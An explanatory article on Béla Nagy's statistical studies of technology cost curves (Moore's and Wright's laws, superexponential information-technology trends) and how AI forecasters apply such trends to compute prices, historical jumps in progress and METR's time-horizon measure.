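# Béla Nagy's experience-curve findings as evidence in debates over forecasting AI progress

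## What did Nagy and his colleagues find?

Technologies tend to become cheaper as people make more of them. An experience curve plots this tendency, with the cost of one unit on the vertical axis and the number of units ever made on the horizontal axis. The idea goes back to Theodore Wright, who described in 1936 how airplanes became cheaper as factories built more of them. A rival idea comes from Gordon Moore, co-founder of the chip maker Intel, whose 1965 observation about computer chips tied progress to time, with performance doubling over a fixed period.

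Béla Nagy, a researcher at the Santa Fe Institute in New Mexico, led two statistical studies of these regularities. In the 2011 study, Nagy's team found that progress in storing, sending and processing information had been faster than exponential for more than a century. In the 2013 study, the team used the records of 62 technologies to compare how well six proposed laws of progress made forecasts. J. Doyne Farmer and Jessika Trancik worked on both papers, John Paul Gonzales on the earlier one and Quan Bui on the later one. Neither study is about artificial intelligence, but people who forecast AI are interested because so many of their arguments extend past trends, and the 2013 study measured how far off such extensions usually are.

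### Moore's law and Wright's law

Moore's own claim was narrow. He expected the number of transistors on a given area of chip to double every year, and in 1975 he changed that to every two years. The generalized version covers any technology, and under it unit cost falls exponentially with time:

y = B·e^(−mt)

Here y is the cost of one unit in inflation-adjusted dollars, t is time in years, B is a constant that sets the starting level, and m is the rate of decline. If m = 0.10, cost falls by about 9.5% a year.

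Wright's law replaces time with cumulative production, x, which counts every unit made so far:

y = B·x^(−w)

Doubling x multiplies the cost by 2^(−w), so each doubling brings the same percentage cut. The experience curve is a straight line with slope −w when both axes are logarithmic. Each doubling requires factories to make as many new units as they had made in total until then, so if output holds steady, the cuts come further and further apart.

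The formulas imply different causes of progress, although they look equivalent. If Moore's law is true, progress is what *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress* (Nagy, Farmer and colleagues, 2013) calls "inexorable", and costs fall over time whatever anyone spends on research. Economists often read Wright's law as learning by doing, with cumulative production standing in for effort. On that reading, a government that buys more solar panels makes them cheaper.

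### The database and the six candidates

Testing these ideas takes long records of both cost and production. Trancik told MIT News that there were plenty of proposals but that "the data to test the hypotheses is hard to come by." The team gathered data from research articles, government reports and market research and put it online as the Performance Curve Database. Our World in Data's *The cost of 66 different technologies over time*, which draws mostly on that database, lists personal communications and about ten earlier studies among its sources, the oldest study from 1984.

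To qualify for the 2013 test, a technology needed at least ten years of unbroken cost (or price) and production figures, and a unit that kept the same function throughout. Sixty-two data series qualified, each 10 to 39 years long, covering chemicals, hardware, energy and a mixed group that includes beer. They are not a random sample of inventions, because the researchers chose technologies with available data and the ten-year rule excluded any that failed early. Nagy and his colleagues also conceded that unit cost is a crude measure, since a transistor in a modern chip differs from the separate component of decades ago. The figures almost certainly contain sizable errors that nobody can quantify.

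Besides Moore's and Wright's laws, the team tested four formulas from the literature. Goddard had argued that costs fall only through economies of scale, so cost depends on the current year's output alone. Sinclair, Klepper and Cohen had combined scale with accumulated experience, and Nordhaus had combined experience with time. The fourth was Wright's law with a one-year lag. In the table, q is annual production, and a, b and c are constants that the researcher estimates for each technology.

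| Law | What cost depends on | Formula |
|---|---|---|
| Moore | Time | log y = a·t + b |
| Wright | Cumulative production | log y = a·log x + b |
| Lagged Wright | Cumulative production up to last year | log y = a·log(x − q) + b |
| Goddard | This year's production | log y = a·log q + b |
| Sinclair, Klepper and Cohen | This year's production and earlier experience | log y = a·log q + c·log(x − q) + b |
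| Nordhaus | Time and cumulative production | log y = a·t + c·log x + b |

### How the test worked

A formula with more constants will nearly always fit past data better, which is no evidence that it can forecast. The team therefore tested the formulas by hindcasting. They picked a past year, fitted each formula only to the data before it, forecast costs for later years, and compared the forecasts with the actual costs. They repeated this for every technology, every formula, and every possible pair of starting year and later year. They measured each error as the base-10 logarithm of the actual cost minus that of the forecast, so an error of 0.5 in either direction means the forecast was too high or too low by a factor of about three.

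Errors grow as forecasts reach further ahead, and a bad forecast for one year usually comes with a bad forecast for the next, so simple averages would mislead. After trying many statistical models, Nagy and colleagues settled on one in which the square root of the absolute error rises in a straight line with the number of years ahead, h:

√|error| = α + β·h

Nagy and his colleagues chose the square root because it made the straight line fit best. Each law has its own α and β, and each technology can deviate from those values by its own amount. They fitted this model to 37,745 hindcasting errors.

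Nagy and his colleagues excluded Nordhaus's formula before that stage because it fitted past data well but produced large, erratic errors on new data, the usual sign of overfitting. For the remaining five formulas, α lay between 0.16 and 0.19 and β between 0.024 and 0.028. If α is 0.175 and β is 0.025, the root error one year ahead is 0.20. Its square is 0.04, and 10^0.04 is about 1.1, so a typical forecast misses by a factor of about 1.1. Ten years ahead, the root error is 0.425, its square is about 0.18, and the factor is about 1.5. A technology whose cost falls at a continuous rate of 10% a year becomes 2.7 times cheaper in a decade, so a forecast with an error of that size is still useful, if rough.

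A miss of 10% after only one year may seem large. It arises partly because the team fitted each line to the whole past series and did not shift it to pass through the latest observation. If cost has recently drifted off its trend, the forecast is wrong from the start. This is why their forecast for solar electricity drops sharply in its first year. They kept the method because it matched how earlier writers had stated the laws and gave more stable errors.

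### A narrow win for Wright's law

Wright's law produced the most accurate forecasts, with Moore's law close behind. Goddard's formula did significantly worse than the others at short range, and the Sinclair, Klepper and Cohen formula did worse at long range, probably because its extra constant makes overfitting more likely. Moore's law also did somewhat worse at long range. In the statistical comparison of how fast errors grow, it was right on the boundary of being rejected in favor of Wright's law.

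Nagy and colleagues drew a modest conclusion about causes from the performance of Goddard's law. It was less accurate than Wright's law at short range, so accumulated experience must hold some information that the current year's output lacks, which suggests that learning matters. But the difference was small, so economies of scale probably matter too.

The size of the forecasting error varied about ten times as much between technologies as between laws. The growth rate β for a single technology could be as much as 0.018 below the average or 0.015 above it. With α held at its average, the typical ten-year error therefore ranged from a factor of about 1.15 to about 2.1. Beer, sodium, refined cane sugar and aluminum were among the easiest to forecast. A forecaster who applies the typical error factor of 1.5 to something new assumes that it resembles the average of the 62 technologies. Nagy and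 his colleagues made that assumption openly in their "key postulate" that the same kind of process drives costs everywhere and only the constants differ.

Their error figures are also averages, and they warned readers against treating them as confidence limits. In *How predictable is technological progress?*, Farmer and Lafond (2015) treated Moore's law as a random walk with a steady downward drift. They derived how forecast errors should be distributed at each forecast horizon and tested the result by hindcasting on 53 technologies. The method worked well, so forecasters can use it to attach probabilities to a range of future costs.

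### Why the two laws are so hard to separate

It is odd that a law about time and a law about production should perform almost equally well. Sahal had worked out a possible reason in 1979. Suppose that cost follows Moore's law, and that cumulative production also grows exponentially, at rate g:

y = B·e^(−mt) and x = A·e^(gt)

Solve the equation for production to get time, t = ln(x/A)/g, and put that into the equation for cost:

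y = B·e^(−(m/g)·ln(x/A)) = B·(x/A)^(−m/g)

Time no longer appears in the equation, and since A and B are constants, this is Wright's law with w = m/g. This result, Sahal's identity, means that if cost falls exponentially while production grows exponentially, the data will form a perfect experience curve, whether or not experience caused the fall in cost.

For example, if cost falls at a continuous rate of 10% a year and cumulative production grows at 20%, then w = 0.10/0.20 = 0.5. Each doubling of production therefore multiplies cost by 2^(−0.5), or 0.71, a cut of 29%. Calculating from time gives the same result, because production growing at 20% doubles in about three and a half years, and cost falling at 10% a year drops 29% in that time.

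Nagy's team checked the identity against the data by measuring w directly for each technology and comparing it with m/g. The two values were close, which follows mostly from algebra. The new finding was that production had grown roughly exponentially in almost every case, though the fit to an exponential ranged from very good to rather poor. Nobody had shown this before across so many industries. In an abstract on the Oxford Martin School's website, Nagy called the relation "Sahal's Law" and presented it as a framework that could reconcile the two camps.

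The two laws agree only while production grows at a steady rate. Suppose that in the example above, growth in cumulative production jumps from 20% to 40% a year. Under Moore's law, cost keeps falling at 10% a year. Under Wright's law with w = 0.5, it falls at 20%. Testing which is right requires technologies whose production did not grow exponentially, and Nagy and colleagues stated that their database did not have enough of them. The narrow win for Wright's law is therefore weak evidence that production causes progress. Wright's law also had an advantage in the hindcasts, because it predicts cost from production and was given the actual production figures. A real forecaster has to predict production first, and any error in that prediction carries over into the cost forecast.

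Later work has not settled which law forecasts better. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) compared their forecast errors again and found Wright's law only slightly ahead. When one law overshot, the other usually did too, by a similar amount. Wright's law looked a little better at the longest ranges, but there were few forecasts that long. As of November 2026, Baumgärtner and Farmer (2026), in *Will national renewable costs continue declining?*, still ranked the two as the best statistical methods found so far for forecasting average global costs from past data, and regarded the choice between them as open.

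Moore's law and Wright's law will eventually give different forecasts for solar and wind power. If these technologies kept spreading at their current exponential rates, they would supply all the world's useful energy by around 2036, so growth has to slow before then. Baumgärtner and Farmer put the median cost of solar electricity in 2050 at about $8 per megawatt-hour if Moore's law holds. They got $12 to $15 with Wright's law and plausible scenarios for slower growth. They judged this gap of 50% or more to be small compared with the uncertainty in either forecast.

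### The 2011 study: faster than exponential

The series in the 2013 study cover at most 39 years, and a gentle curve is hard to tell from a straight line over so short a period. *Superexponential Long-term Trends in Information Technology* (Nagy, Farmer and colleagues, 2011) used much longer records, which Heebyung Koh and Christopher Magee had published in 2006. Koh and Magee tracked functions instead of devices. Their storage record runs from punch cards through magnetic tape and magnetic disks to optical disks. Their record for sending information covers single, coaxial and optical cables. Their record for computing speed runs from mechanical calculators through vacuum tubes and transistors to integrated circuits.

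Each of the three functions has two measures, raw performance and performance per dollar, for a total of six data series. For computing, the per-dollar measure is the amount of computing a dollar buys, adjusted for inflation, which forecasters call price-performance. Five of the six series go back to the nineteenth century. Each series includes only results that beat all earlier ones, so missing data on mediocre machines doesn't affect it.

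Koh and Magee had drawn a straight line through the logarithm of each series, which amounts to assuming steady exponential growth. Nagy's team found that the leftover errors did not behave as that assumption requires. The trend was bent, and errors close together in time resembled each other. So they allowed for correlated errors and fitted a more flexible curve:

y(t) = [1 + λ(α + βt)]^(1/λ)

In this formula, y is performance, which rises over time, α and β are the level and slope of the trend, and λ sets its shape. As λ approaches zero, the formula becomes the ordinary exponential e^(α+βt), which has a constant doubling time. If λ is positive, growth is slower than exponential. If λ is negative, the expression in square brackets shrinks over time, and performance rises because the exponent 1/λ is also negative. Growth keeps speeding up in this case because the growth rate at any moment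 is β divided by the shrinking bracket.

The doubling time then falls by a constant 0.693 × |λ| years each year. For example, with a made-up value of λ = −0.1, a doubling time of two years would shrink by about 0.07 years annually and reach zero in about 29 years. At that date the bracket is zero and the formula gives infinite performance. Mathematicians call this a finite-time singularity, and the fitted curve has one in the year −(α + 1/λ)/β.

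In all six series, λ was negative by a statistically significant margin. This rules out a plain exponential as a description of these records. Growth was superexponential, meaning that doubling times got shorter.

### Which curve?

After rejecting the simple exponential, Nagy and his colleagues compared their own curve, a form of hyperbola, with two others. One was a two-piece exponential, in which growth is steady at one rate until a breakpoint and steady at another rate afterward. The economist William Nordhaus had described computing this way, with a major break around the Second World War. Nagy's team estimated the breakpoint from the data to avoid choosing a convenient date by eye. The other was the double exponential of the inventor and futurist Ray Kurzweil, in which the growth rate grows exponentially. This curve accelerates forever but never reaches infinity at a finite date.

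The team compared the curves using the Bayesian information criterion, which favors a good fit but penalizes each extra constant. The two-piece exponential scored better than the hyperbola on five of the six measures, and the hyperbola scored better than the double exponential on four. A separate test also rejected the plain exponential in favor of the two-piece version on all six. But the differences between the three superexponential candidates were far too small to show which was best. Their curves nearly coincide over the years with data and diverge widely outside them.

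Nagy and his colleagues doubted the two-piece exponential despite its scores. They expected it to forecast poorly because nothing in the model explains why a trend that can break once should not break again. They also chose not to interpret its breakpoints as technological revolutions.

In an appendix, they suggested how a curve like theirs could arise. The same formula follows if an innovation arrives only when the last of many separate requirements is met, and if its cost depends in a particular way on how surprising its timing is. But this holds whether λ is positive, zero or negative, so the derivation makes the family of curves more natural without explaining why information technology follows an accelerating one.

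Their main caveat was that these findings describe the past. They fitted the curves to the whole of each series, with no data held back for testing, and called such fits "unreliable" as a guide to future performance. In the 2013 study, by contrast, every score came from a forecast of data that had not been used to fit the formula. The singularity dates are weaker still, because the researchers judged their margins of error too large for any meaningful timing.

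They also distinguished their singularity from the "technological singularity" of Kurzweil and the novelist Vernor Vinge, the supposed point at which machine intelligence advances beyond human understanding. Their singularity is the date at which the formula for the hyperbola divides by zero and predicted performance becomes infinite. Actual performance cannot become infinite, so if the hyperbola is right, the trend has to break down before that date, perhaps because of physical limits or the rising price of chip factories.

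Three of the four authors made a bolder claim in another paper that year. In *The singularity as a phase transition*, Nagy, Farmer and Gonzales (2011) argued that a finite-time singularity is best read as a warning that the system will switch to some other mode of behavior, and that debates over the technological singularity should take such scenarios seriously. They complained that Kurzweil had derived hyperbolic growth in an appendix and then dismissed it because infinite knowledge seemed absurd. In their leading example, Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues fitted a hyperbola to world population in 1960 and got a singularity on November 13, 2026. Population growth left the curve long before that date, mostly because people had fewer children. This fits the argument that the system would switch to another mode, but the switch came early and was a slowdown.

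In the 2013 paper, Nagy and his colleagues briefly discussed the long records, which they took as a sign that Moore's law is a fair approximation only over short spans and that Wright's law might clearly outperform it over longer ones. That would make sense if production had sped up along with performance. But the 2011 analysis used only dates and performance, without production figures, so Wright's law has not been tested on the century-long data.

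## How have AI forecasters used the findings?

Few AI forecasters cite Nagy directly. More use the same records of computing prices, or reason similarly from other histories of technology. Nagy does not seem to have published a forecast about AI. Nagy's 2011 paper with Farmer and Gonzales on the technological singularity comes closest.

### Direct citations

The clearest citation is in *Exponential and non-exponential trends in information technology*, which Luke Muehlhauser and Lila Rieber wrote in 2014 for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies the risks of advanced AI. They wanted to correct the impression, which many readers took from Kurzweil and other popular authors, that all information technologies improve exponentially all the time. They cited the 2013 study as evidence that exponential trends are surprisingly common. Then they gave counterexamples,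 two of which drew on Nagy's Performance Curve Database along with other sources.

The amount of DRAM (a computer's main working memory) that a dollar bought rose almost exactly exponentially for many years and then slowed. The capacity of DRAM chips followed a similar path. It doubled every year and a half for two decades, every two years from 1998, and only once between 2006 and 2010.

The other was hard drives. Their cost per gigabyte fell exponentially for about 30 years, until floods in Thailand destroyed some of the factories in October 2011. Prices rose for a while and then stayed fairly flat. No formula based on past prices could have predicted the flood. Computation per dollar, however, stayed on its exponential trend up to 2014, even though processor clock speeds had departed from theirs in 2004.

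None of this contradicts the 2013 study, in which forecast errors grew with the horizon and varied greatly between technologies. The fact that exponential trends are common is a reason to start a forecast from one, but citing the study isn't enough to justify relying on that trend for 20 years.

The writer Gwern Branwen also lists the 2013 study in an online bibliography, the *'experience curve' directory*, but doesn't make a forecast from it. Others reason similarly from different evidence. *Forecasting AI Progress* (Gruetzemacher, Dorner and colleagues, 2020) described trend extrapolation as the most widely used statistical technique in forecasting. Its best example was a 1995 textbook in which Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig extrapolated the ratings of chess programs and correctly predicted that a machine would overtake Garry Kasparov in 1997.

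### The price of computing

Forecasters first used computing prices to predict AI progress by estimating how many operations per second a human brain performs, then working out when a machine that fast would be affordable. According to the AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), the roboticist Hans Moravec used this method in 1988 to predict artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with roughly the full range of human abilities, by 2010. In 1999 Moravec revised his date to 2040. Kurzweil and the AI researcher Shane Legg predicted AGI in the late 2020s.

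Forecasts that use computing prices to date AGI depend heavily on how fast those prices fall. Suppose that AGI requires computing to become 1,000 times cheaper. That would take 12 years if prices fell tenfold every four years, and 36 years if they fell tenfold every 12 years.

AI Impacts, a research group that collects evidence about the future of AI, has published estimates close to both of these rates. It concluded in *Trends in the cost of computing* (2015) that computing power per dollar had grown tenfold about every four years over the previous quarter century. The page does not cite Nagy, but one of its four sources is Muehlhauser and Rieber's data, which extended Koh and Magee's records to 2014. In that series, a tenfold gain took about 20 years before the 1940s, about five years on average from 1940 to 2014, and four years from 2000 to 2014. Nagy's team had measured the same shortening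 in 2011.

Nordhaus's findings do not independently confirm Nagy's 2011 study, however. The study's computing series used Koh and Magee's records, and AI Impacts found that most of their figures came from Moravec, who had also supplied much of Nordhaus's data. Nordhaus also found that growth sped up unevenly, from below 30% a year in the 1960s and 1970s to around 80% a year after 1980.

Two years later, AI Impacts (2017) found a much slower rate in recent prices. It compared graphics processing units (GPUs), the chips that do most AI computing, by launch price and theoretical peak speed in 32-bit arithmetic. The best speed per dollar had risen tenfold every 10 to 16 years. A separate set of benchmark results showed a tenfold rise every 12 years. Neither set showed any slowing between 2011 and 2017, so any slowdown came earlier.

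Katja Grace (2017) of AI Impacts doubted the result of what she called a "cursed investigation". Many of the new prices were lower than the old trend predicted, which would be odd if progress had slowed. She suspected that the old and new figures measured performance differently and that the conversion between them was bad. Later studies at least partly contradict the 2017 result. *Trends in GPU price-performance* reported considerably faster growth than most earlier work on GPUs. Coyle and Hampton (2023), in *Twenty-first century progress in computing*, included cloud computing and new types of chip and found that costs were still falling rapidly. They did find a slowdown, but only from the mid-2010s.

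The most recent figure, from the research group Epoch AI, is that the performance buyers of AI chips got per dollar rose by about 49% a year after inflation from 2023 to 2025, with a 90% confidence interval of 36% to 66%. At that rate, a tenfold gain would take about 5.8 years, or between 4.5 and 7.5 years across the interval.

| Period | What the figure measures | Years for a tenfold gain | Source |
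|---|---|---|---|
| About 1990–2015 | Instructions or arithmetic operations per second per dollar, on various machines | About 4 | AI Impacts |
| 2011–2017 | Peak 32-bit speed per dollar of the most cost-effective GPUs, at launch prices | 10–16 | AI Impacts |
| 2023–2025 | Peak speed per dollar, adjusted for precision and averaged over all spending on AI chips | About 5.8 | Epoch AI |

AI Impacts tracked the best deal on the market, while Epoch AI tracked what the average dollar bought, so the table does not show a slump followed by a recovery. Most of the spending Epoch tracked went to Nvidia's high-margin chips, and Epoch's average can rise just because buyers move to newer chips. That average grew by only 6% a year until mid-2024, then roughly doubled each year as Nvidia's Blackwell generation took over.

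AI Impacts and Epoch AI also treat numerical precision differently. AI programs can often use shorter, less exact numbers, which chips process faster. AI Impacts counted only 32-bit operations. Epoch AI multiplies the number of operations by the number of bits in each, so a chip that doubles its speed by halving its precision gets the same score. Nvidia's specialized circuits for AI arithmetic do raise the score. They first appeared in 2017, when AI Impacts' record ended.

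Three years is a short record, but Epoch AI also compares two Nvidia chips over nine years. The GB300, from 2025, is about 37 times as cost-effective as the P100 was in 2016. That also works out to an improvement of about 49% a year, though two chips are too few to establish a trend.

Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?*, found that 16-bit performance doubled every 1.43 years and release prices about every five years, which implies that performance per dollar doubled roughly every two years. Memory capacity and bandwidth doubled only every 3.3 to 3.4 years, so capacity and bandwidth per dollar doubled about once a decade. Rates based on arithmetic performance are therefore too optimistic for AI work limited by memory.

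### Will the price of computing fall faster than exponentially?

If doubling times keep getting shorter, as they did in Nagy's 2011 study, forecasts that assume a fixed growth rate will eventually be too low. A contributor to LessWrong, an online forum popular with AI forecasters, argued for such a trend in *Super-Exponential versus Exponential Growth in Compute Price-Performance* (2023). The post does not mention Nagy. It uses Kurzweil's chart and a double exponential curve, on which the doubling time had fallen to 0.93 years by 2023.

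Recent studies had found doubling times of two to three years. The author attributed this to the studies covering only one kind of hardware, the GPU. Each kind improves slowly at first, then quickly, then levels off, and the long trend continues because another kind takes over. Computing would be about 10 times cheaper in 2030 than in 2023 under an exponential forecast, and roughly 1,000 times cheaper under the author's curve.

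Commenters were skeptical. One asked how the curve could give a 1,000-fold gain in seven years. A constant doubling time of 0.93 years gives a gain of only about 180-fold, and the doubling time would have to average 0.7 years to reach 1,000-fold. The author replied that the curve was an "eyeballed" fit and the number was rough, but guessed that the gain would be at least a hundredfold.

The same commenter asked about backtesting (another name for hindcasting), and the author reported no such test. This seems to me the most serious gap, because hindcasting could check the post's claim that ten-year exponential forecasts would always have been too low throughout the past century.

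Nordhaus's figures suggest a counterexample. Growth was much faster from 1940 to 1960 than over the next two decades, so an exponential forecast made in 1960 would have been too high.

Another objection was that chips face physical limits. Transistors cannot be smaller than atoms, and Landauer's principle, a law of thermodynamics, sets a minimum energy for erasing a bit of information. The author answered that prices can fall through cheaper manufacturing even if chips get no faster. That is true, but it does not explain why prices should fall at an accelerating rate.

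A former chip designer countered with data suggesting that progress was slowing. On Wikipedia's list of computing prices, successive hundredfold improvements from 1997 took six, nine and eleven years. The list is weak evidence, since AI Impacts had called an earlier version dubious in 2015, but purchases since the post do not fit the accelerating curve either. A doubling time of 0.93 years would have raised performance per dollar about eightfold between early 2023 and late 2025. Epoch AI's average rose about 2.5-fold, and came near the predicted pace only during the switch to Blackwell chips. High profit margins may hide some of the technical progress, but forecasters need the prices AI developers pay to estimate what they can afford.

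### Sudden jumps

A smooth curve of any shape can also fail to predict progress because a single advance jumps far ahead of it. Forecasters care about this because a sudden jump in AI could leave little time to prepare, or give one developer a decisive lead. AI Impacts looked for precedents in its *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015), which it expanded until 2020. Its method resembles that of Nagy's 2013 study in using the histories of many technologies to set expectations for a new one.

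AI Impacts measures a jump, which it calls a discontinuity, in years of progress at the previous rate:

jump = (new level − last level) / (past progress per year) − (years since the last level)

In the group's example, a technology stood at 600 units five years ago and had been gaining two units a year. A new invention takes it to 800. The gain of 200 units equals 100 years of progress at that rate, and five years have passed, so the jump is 95 years. For an exponential trend, the same calculation uses logarithms. Researchers decide by judgment whether the past looks linear or exponential and where the current trend began.

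Grace (2020), in *Discontinuous progress in history*, studied 38 trends (her introduction gives the number as 37) and reported ten events that caused large, robust jumps and 53 that caused smaller or less robust ones. The group counts jumps equal to at least ten years of progress at the previous rate, treats those of at least 100 years as large, and calls a jump robust if it clearly departs from a well-established trend. Nuclear weapons are among the ten events. Per unit of weight, explosives had become about four times as powerful over a thousand years, and the first atomic bombs were more than 2,000 times as powerful as the best of them.

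### The *Great Eastern*

Another of the ten is the *Great Eastern*, a British steamship of 1858 designed by Isambard Kingdom Brunel. It shows how much the size of a jump depends on the curve a forecaster draws through earlier data. AI Impacts had no long record for ships in general, so its *Historic trends in ship size* uses the Royal Navy's largest warships instead. This is a reasonable substitute, because three years before the *Great Eastern*, the largest ship in the world was only slightly bigger than the largest warship.

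The *Great Eastern* measured 22,990 tons by an old measure of cargo capacity, compared with 3,759 for the largest earlier warship in the record, the *Duke of Wellington* of 1852. If ship sizes had been growing exponentially, the *Great Eastern* was 416 years early. That figure corresponds to past growth of about 0.43% a year. At that rate, a 6.1-fold increase takes 422 years, and only six had passed since 1852.

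But the warships had been growing at an increasing rate, and AI Impacts found that a hyperbola described them well:

tonnage = [1/(c·year + d)]^(1/3)

Here c and d are constants. This formula is the λ = −3 case of the family that Nagy's team fitted to information technology in 2011, and its singularity falls in about 1869. A curve that passes through the tonnage of the *Duke of Wellington* in 1852 and becomes infinite in 1869 gives 3,110 tons for 1839, close to the 3,104 tons that the *Queen* measured that year.

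The same curve reaches the *Great Eastern*'s size only weeks before the singularity, which makes the ship about 11 years early instead of 416. Because the curve predicts ships of every size by 1869, no ship from 1858, however large, could have been much more than 11 years early. With this curve, the warships no longer show any jumps of more than ten years.

The hyperbola fit past ship sizes well but was a terrible forecast. It implied that ships would become infinitely large, but on many measures it took about 40 years for anyone to build one larger than the *Great Eastern*, which was a commercial failure. If progress has been superexponential, an AI forecaster who expects an exponential will mistake ordinary acceleration for a series of jumps. But one who fits a hyperbola can explain away almost any jump near its singularity, and will then expect growth that cannot happen.

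### From past jumps to AI

AI Impacts (2019) found at least one large, robust jump in 32% of the trends it studied. It would be wrong to give AI the same odds, because the group deliberately favored cases that looked discontinuous. It collected about ninety suggestions from social media, personal contacts, a public bounty and image searches for abrupt graphs. The group therefore regards its frequencies as a loose upper bound for similar technologies. Nagy's 62 technologies probably underrepresent jumps, because each needed an unbroken record and a unit that kept the same function.

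The yearly rate is much lower. Grace found about 0.001 large, robust jumps per trend per year, which implies roughly a 3% chance of such a jump in any one trend over 30 years. Yet such jumps accounted for 14% of all progress on the average trend, and faster growth often followed them. Of 15 trends whose growth rate changed sharply, 14 had a jump at the same time as at least one of the changes.

The study included two measures of AI, and neither jumped more than ten years ahead of its trend. Chess programs improved smoothly from 1984 to 2018. AlexNet, the neural network that won a major image-recognition contest in 2012, was only a few years ahead of the trend, but that trend was based on just two years of earlier results. Both records end before the large language models of the 2020s.

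In *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI*, AI Impacts reviewed the arguments for expecting a jump in progress around AGI. It found none convincing enough to raise the chance above an "extremely low base rate", though it considered the question open. AI Impacts had not yet finished its study of historical jumps and had verified only about five large ones. After the full study, Grace wrote that jumps were more common than she had thought, though still not very common, so the base rate is now a weaker argument against a jump around AGI.

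The later cases also make one argument that AI Impacts rejected look stronger. To replace a human worker, an AI system must be good enough at every part of the job, and by then it may be far better than humans at some parts. AI Impacts replied that this should happen whenever one technology replaces another, yet large jumps are rare. But the first nonstop flight across the Atlantic, in 1919, was a jump of this kind. Airplanes had been getting faster for years without affecting the record for the crossing, because they could not fly far enough. When their range sufficed, they crossed at about four times the speed of the fastest liners. Forecasters could have seen the jump coming if they had followed the speed and range of airplanes rather than only the record for crossing the Atlantic.

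## Does AI progress follow the calendar or the resources put in?

Spending on AI and the computation used to train models have both grown roughly exponentially for years. By Sahal's identity, a forecaster can therefore get a good fit by plotting AI progress against either the date or the resources used. The two forecasts differ only when the growth rate of resources changes.

In the earlier example, cost fell at 10% a year while cumulative production grew at 20%, so w was 0.5. Suppose growth in cumulative production halves to 10% a year. Moore's law still predicts that cost will fall to 37% of its present level in ten years, but Wright's law predicts that it will fall at only 5% a year, to 61%. AI forecasters face the same choice if developers run short of money, chips or electricity, because a trend based on resources predicts that progress will slow and one based on the calendar does not.

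### Evidence from other technologies

Peacetime data rarely let us separate the effect of time from the effect of effort, and *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* explains why. Output can swing widely from year to year, but cumulative production adds up all past years and so smooths out the swings. If output grows at an average of 20% a year, the variance in the growth of cumulative production is only about a tenth of the variance in the growth of output. Cumulative production then grows at an almost steady rate, so even if Wright's law is true, it will predict clearly better than Moore's law only when production is erratic.

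The paper also mentions evidence from Christopher Magee and colleagues that progress follows the calendar. They measured experience by the number of patents per year and found that costs fell exponentially even in fields where patenting did not grow exponentially. However, patents are a loose measure of effort.

War production offers a better test. In *Can stimulating demand drive costs down?*, Lafond, Greenwald and Farmer (2020) studied American factories in the Second World War, when the military bought what the fighting required and price mattered much less than usual. This deals with reverse causality, the problem that in an ordinary market falling prices attract buyers and so can raise production as well as result from it. Wartime orders also soared, leveled off and then fell, so production was far from exponential.

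Ford started making the M-20 armored car in May 1943 and reached a peak of 400 a month that September. Output dropped sharply by the following spring and never returned to its peak, but the labor needed for each car kept falling. Current output therefore cannot explain the labor savings. Experience and time both could, since both kept increasing. Researchers needed data on many products with different production histories to separate the two effects.

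Lafond and his colleagues had three sets of records. One gave monthly labor hours for 152 series of aircraft, ships and vehicles, another the early and late costs of 523 military products, and the third contract prices for branches of the War Department. They estimated how much of the fall in cost came from each cause:

change in log cost = −m − w × (change in log cumulative production)

The term m is the monthly fall in cost that occurs regardless of how much a factory makes. In the labor records, cumulative production grew by 20.1% a month on average, and w was 0.217, so experience cut labor per unit by about 4.4% a month. Time cut it by another 2.2% a month, a third of the total fall. Time accounted for about 60% of the fall in product costs and 54% of the fall in contract prices. The journal version, *Can Stimulating Demand Drive Costs Down?* (2022), also concluded that experience and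 time contributed roughly similar shares.

An equal split would be easy to miss on an ordinary experience curve. Suppose that in the example above, time cuts cost by 5% a year and experience cuts it by another 5%. The true effect of experience is w = 0.25, but a plot of cost against cumulative production gives a slope of 0.5 because it includes the effect of time. If growth in cumulative production halves, cost falls at 7.5% a year and reaches 47% of its present level in ten years, which is between the predictions of the two laws.

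Some of the estimates are weaker than others. When Lafond and colleagues allowed the time trend to differ between branches of the War Department, the effect of experience on contract prices disappeared, although the margins of error were too wide to rule out an effect. They also had to guess how much experience factories had before the war, and other plausible guesses often gave time a larger share, up to about 70%. They had no product-level figures for research spending, which is one of the main inputs to AI progress. Wartime factories also mostly made fixed designs in bulk, while AI developers keep replacing their models. The study is good evidence that time and experience can both matter at once, but it does not justify assuming a fifty-fifty split for AI.

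### METR's time horizon

Forecasters asking the same question about AI need a measure of AI ability with a long enough record. Many use the time horizon from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models. The time horizon is the length of tasks, measured by how long they take people, that an AI system completes at a given success rate, usually 50%.

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes how METR measures a model's 50% horizon. METR pays skilled professionals to attempt tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and averages the times of those who succeed to get each task's length. AI agents then try each task six times. For each model, METR fits an S-shaped curve relating task length to the chance of success, and the 50% horizon is the length at which that chance is 50%.

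A two-hour horizon refers to how long tasks take people, and the AI usually finishes much faster when it succeeds. An AI with that horizon can't necessarily do everything a person can do in two hours, because METR's tasks are self-contained and have clear criteria for success, and the human times are those of people new to the problem, such as freelancers. Performance is uneven even on these tasks. GPT-5, which had a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes, always succeeded at about a third of the tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

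In January 2026, METR (2026) estimated that horizons had doubled every 196 days from 2019 to 2025. The doubling time was 131 days for models released since 2023, and 89 days for those since 2024. A calendar forecast depends heavily on which period is used. Claude Opus 4.5 had a horizon of 5.3 hours, about five doublings short of a working month of 167 hours. Those doublings would take 2.7 years at the slowest rate and 1.2 years at the fastest.

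The growth rate is more reliable than the horizons themselves. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (2026), ErnestScribbler, a LessWrong contributor, allowed for uncertainty in the human times and for people who had tried a task and failed. Doubling times changed by less than 10% in every variation, but counting failed attempts raised the horizons by 28% to 47%. An error that makes every task look 40% shorter than it is would lower every horizon without changing the growth rate. The growth rate would change if the error grew with task length. This could have happened, because METR may have hired stronger people for the harder tasks, but ErnestScribbler had no data to test it.

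METR's time-horizon measurements are least reliable for long tasks. It had measured human times for only five of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more and used estimates for the others. In May 2026 it began warning that measurements of horizons above 16 hours were unreliable with its current tasks. Its November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), also described these capabilities as "getting harder to measure".

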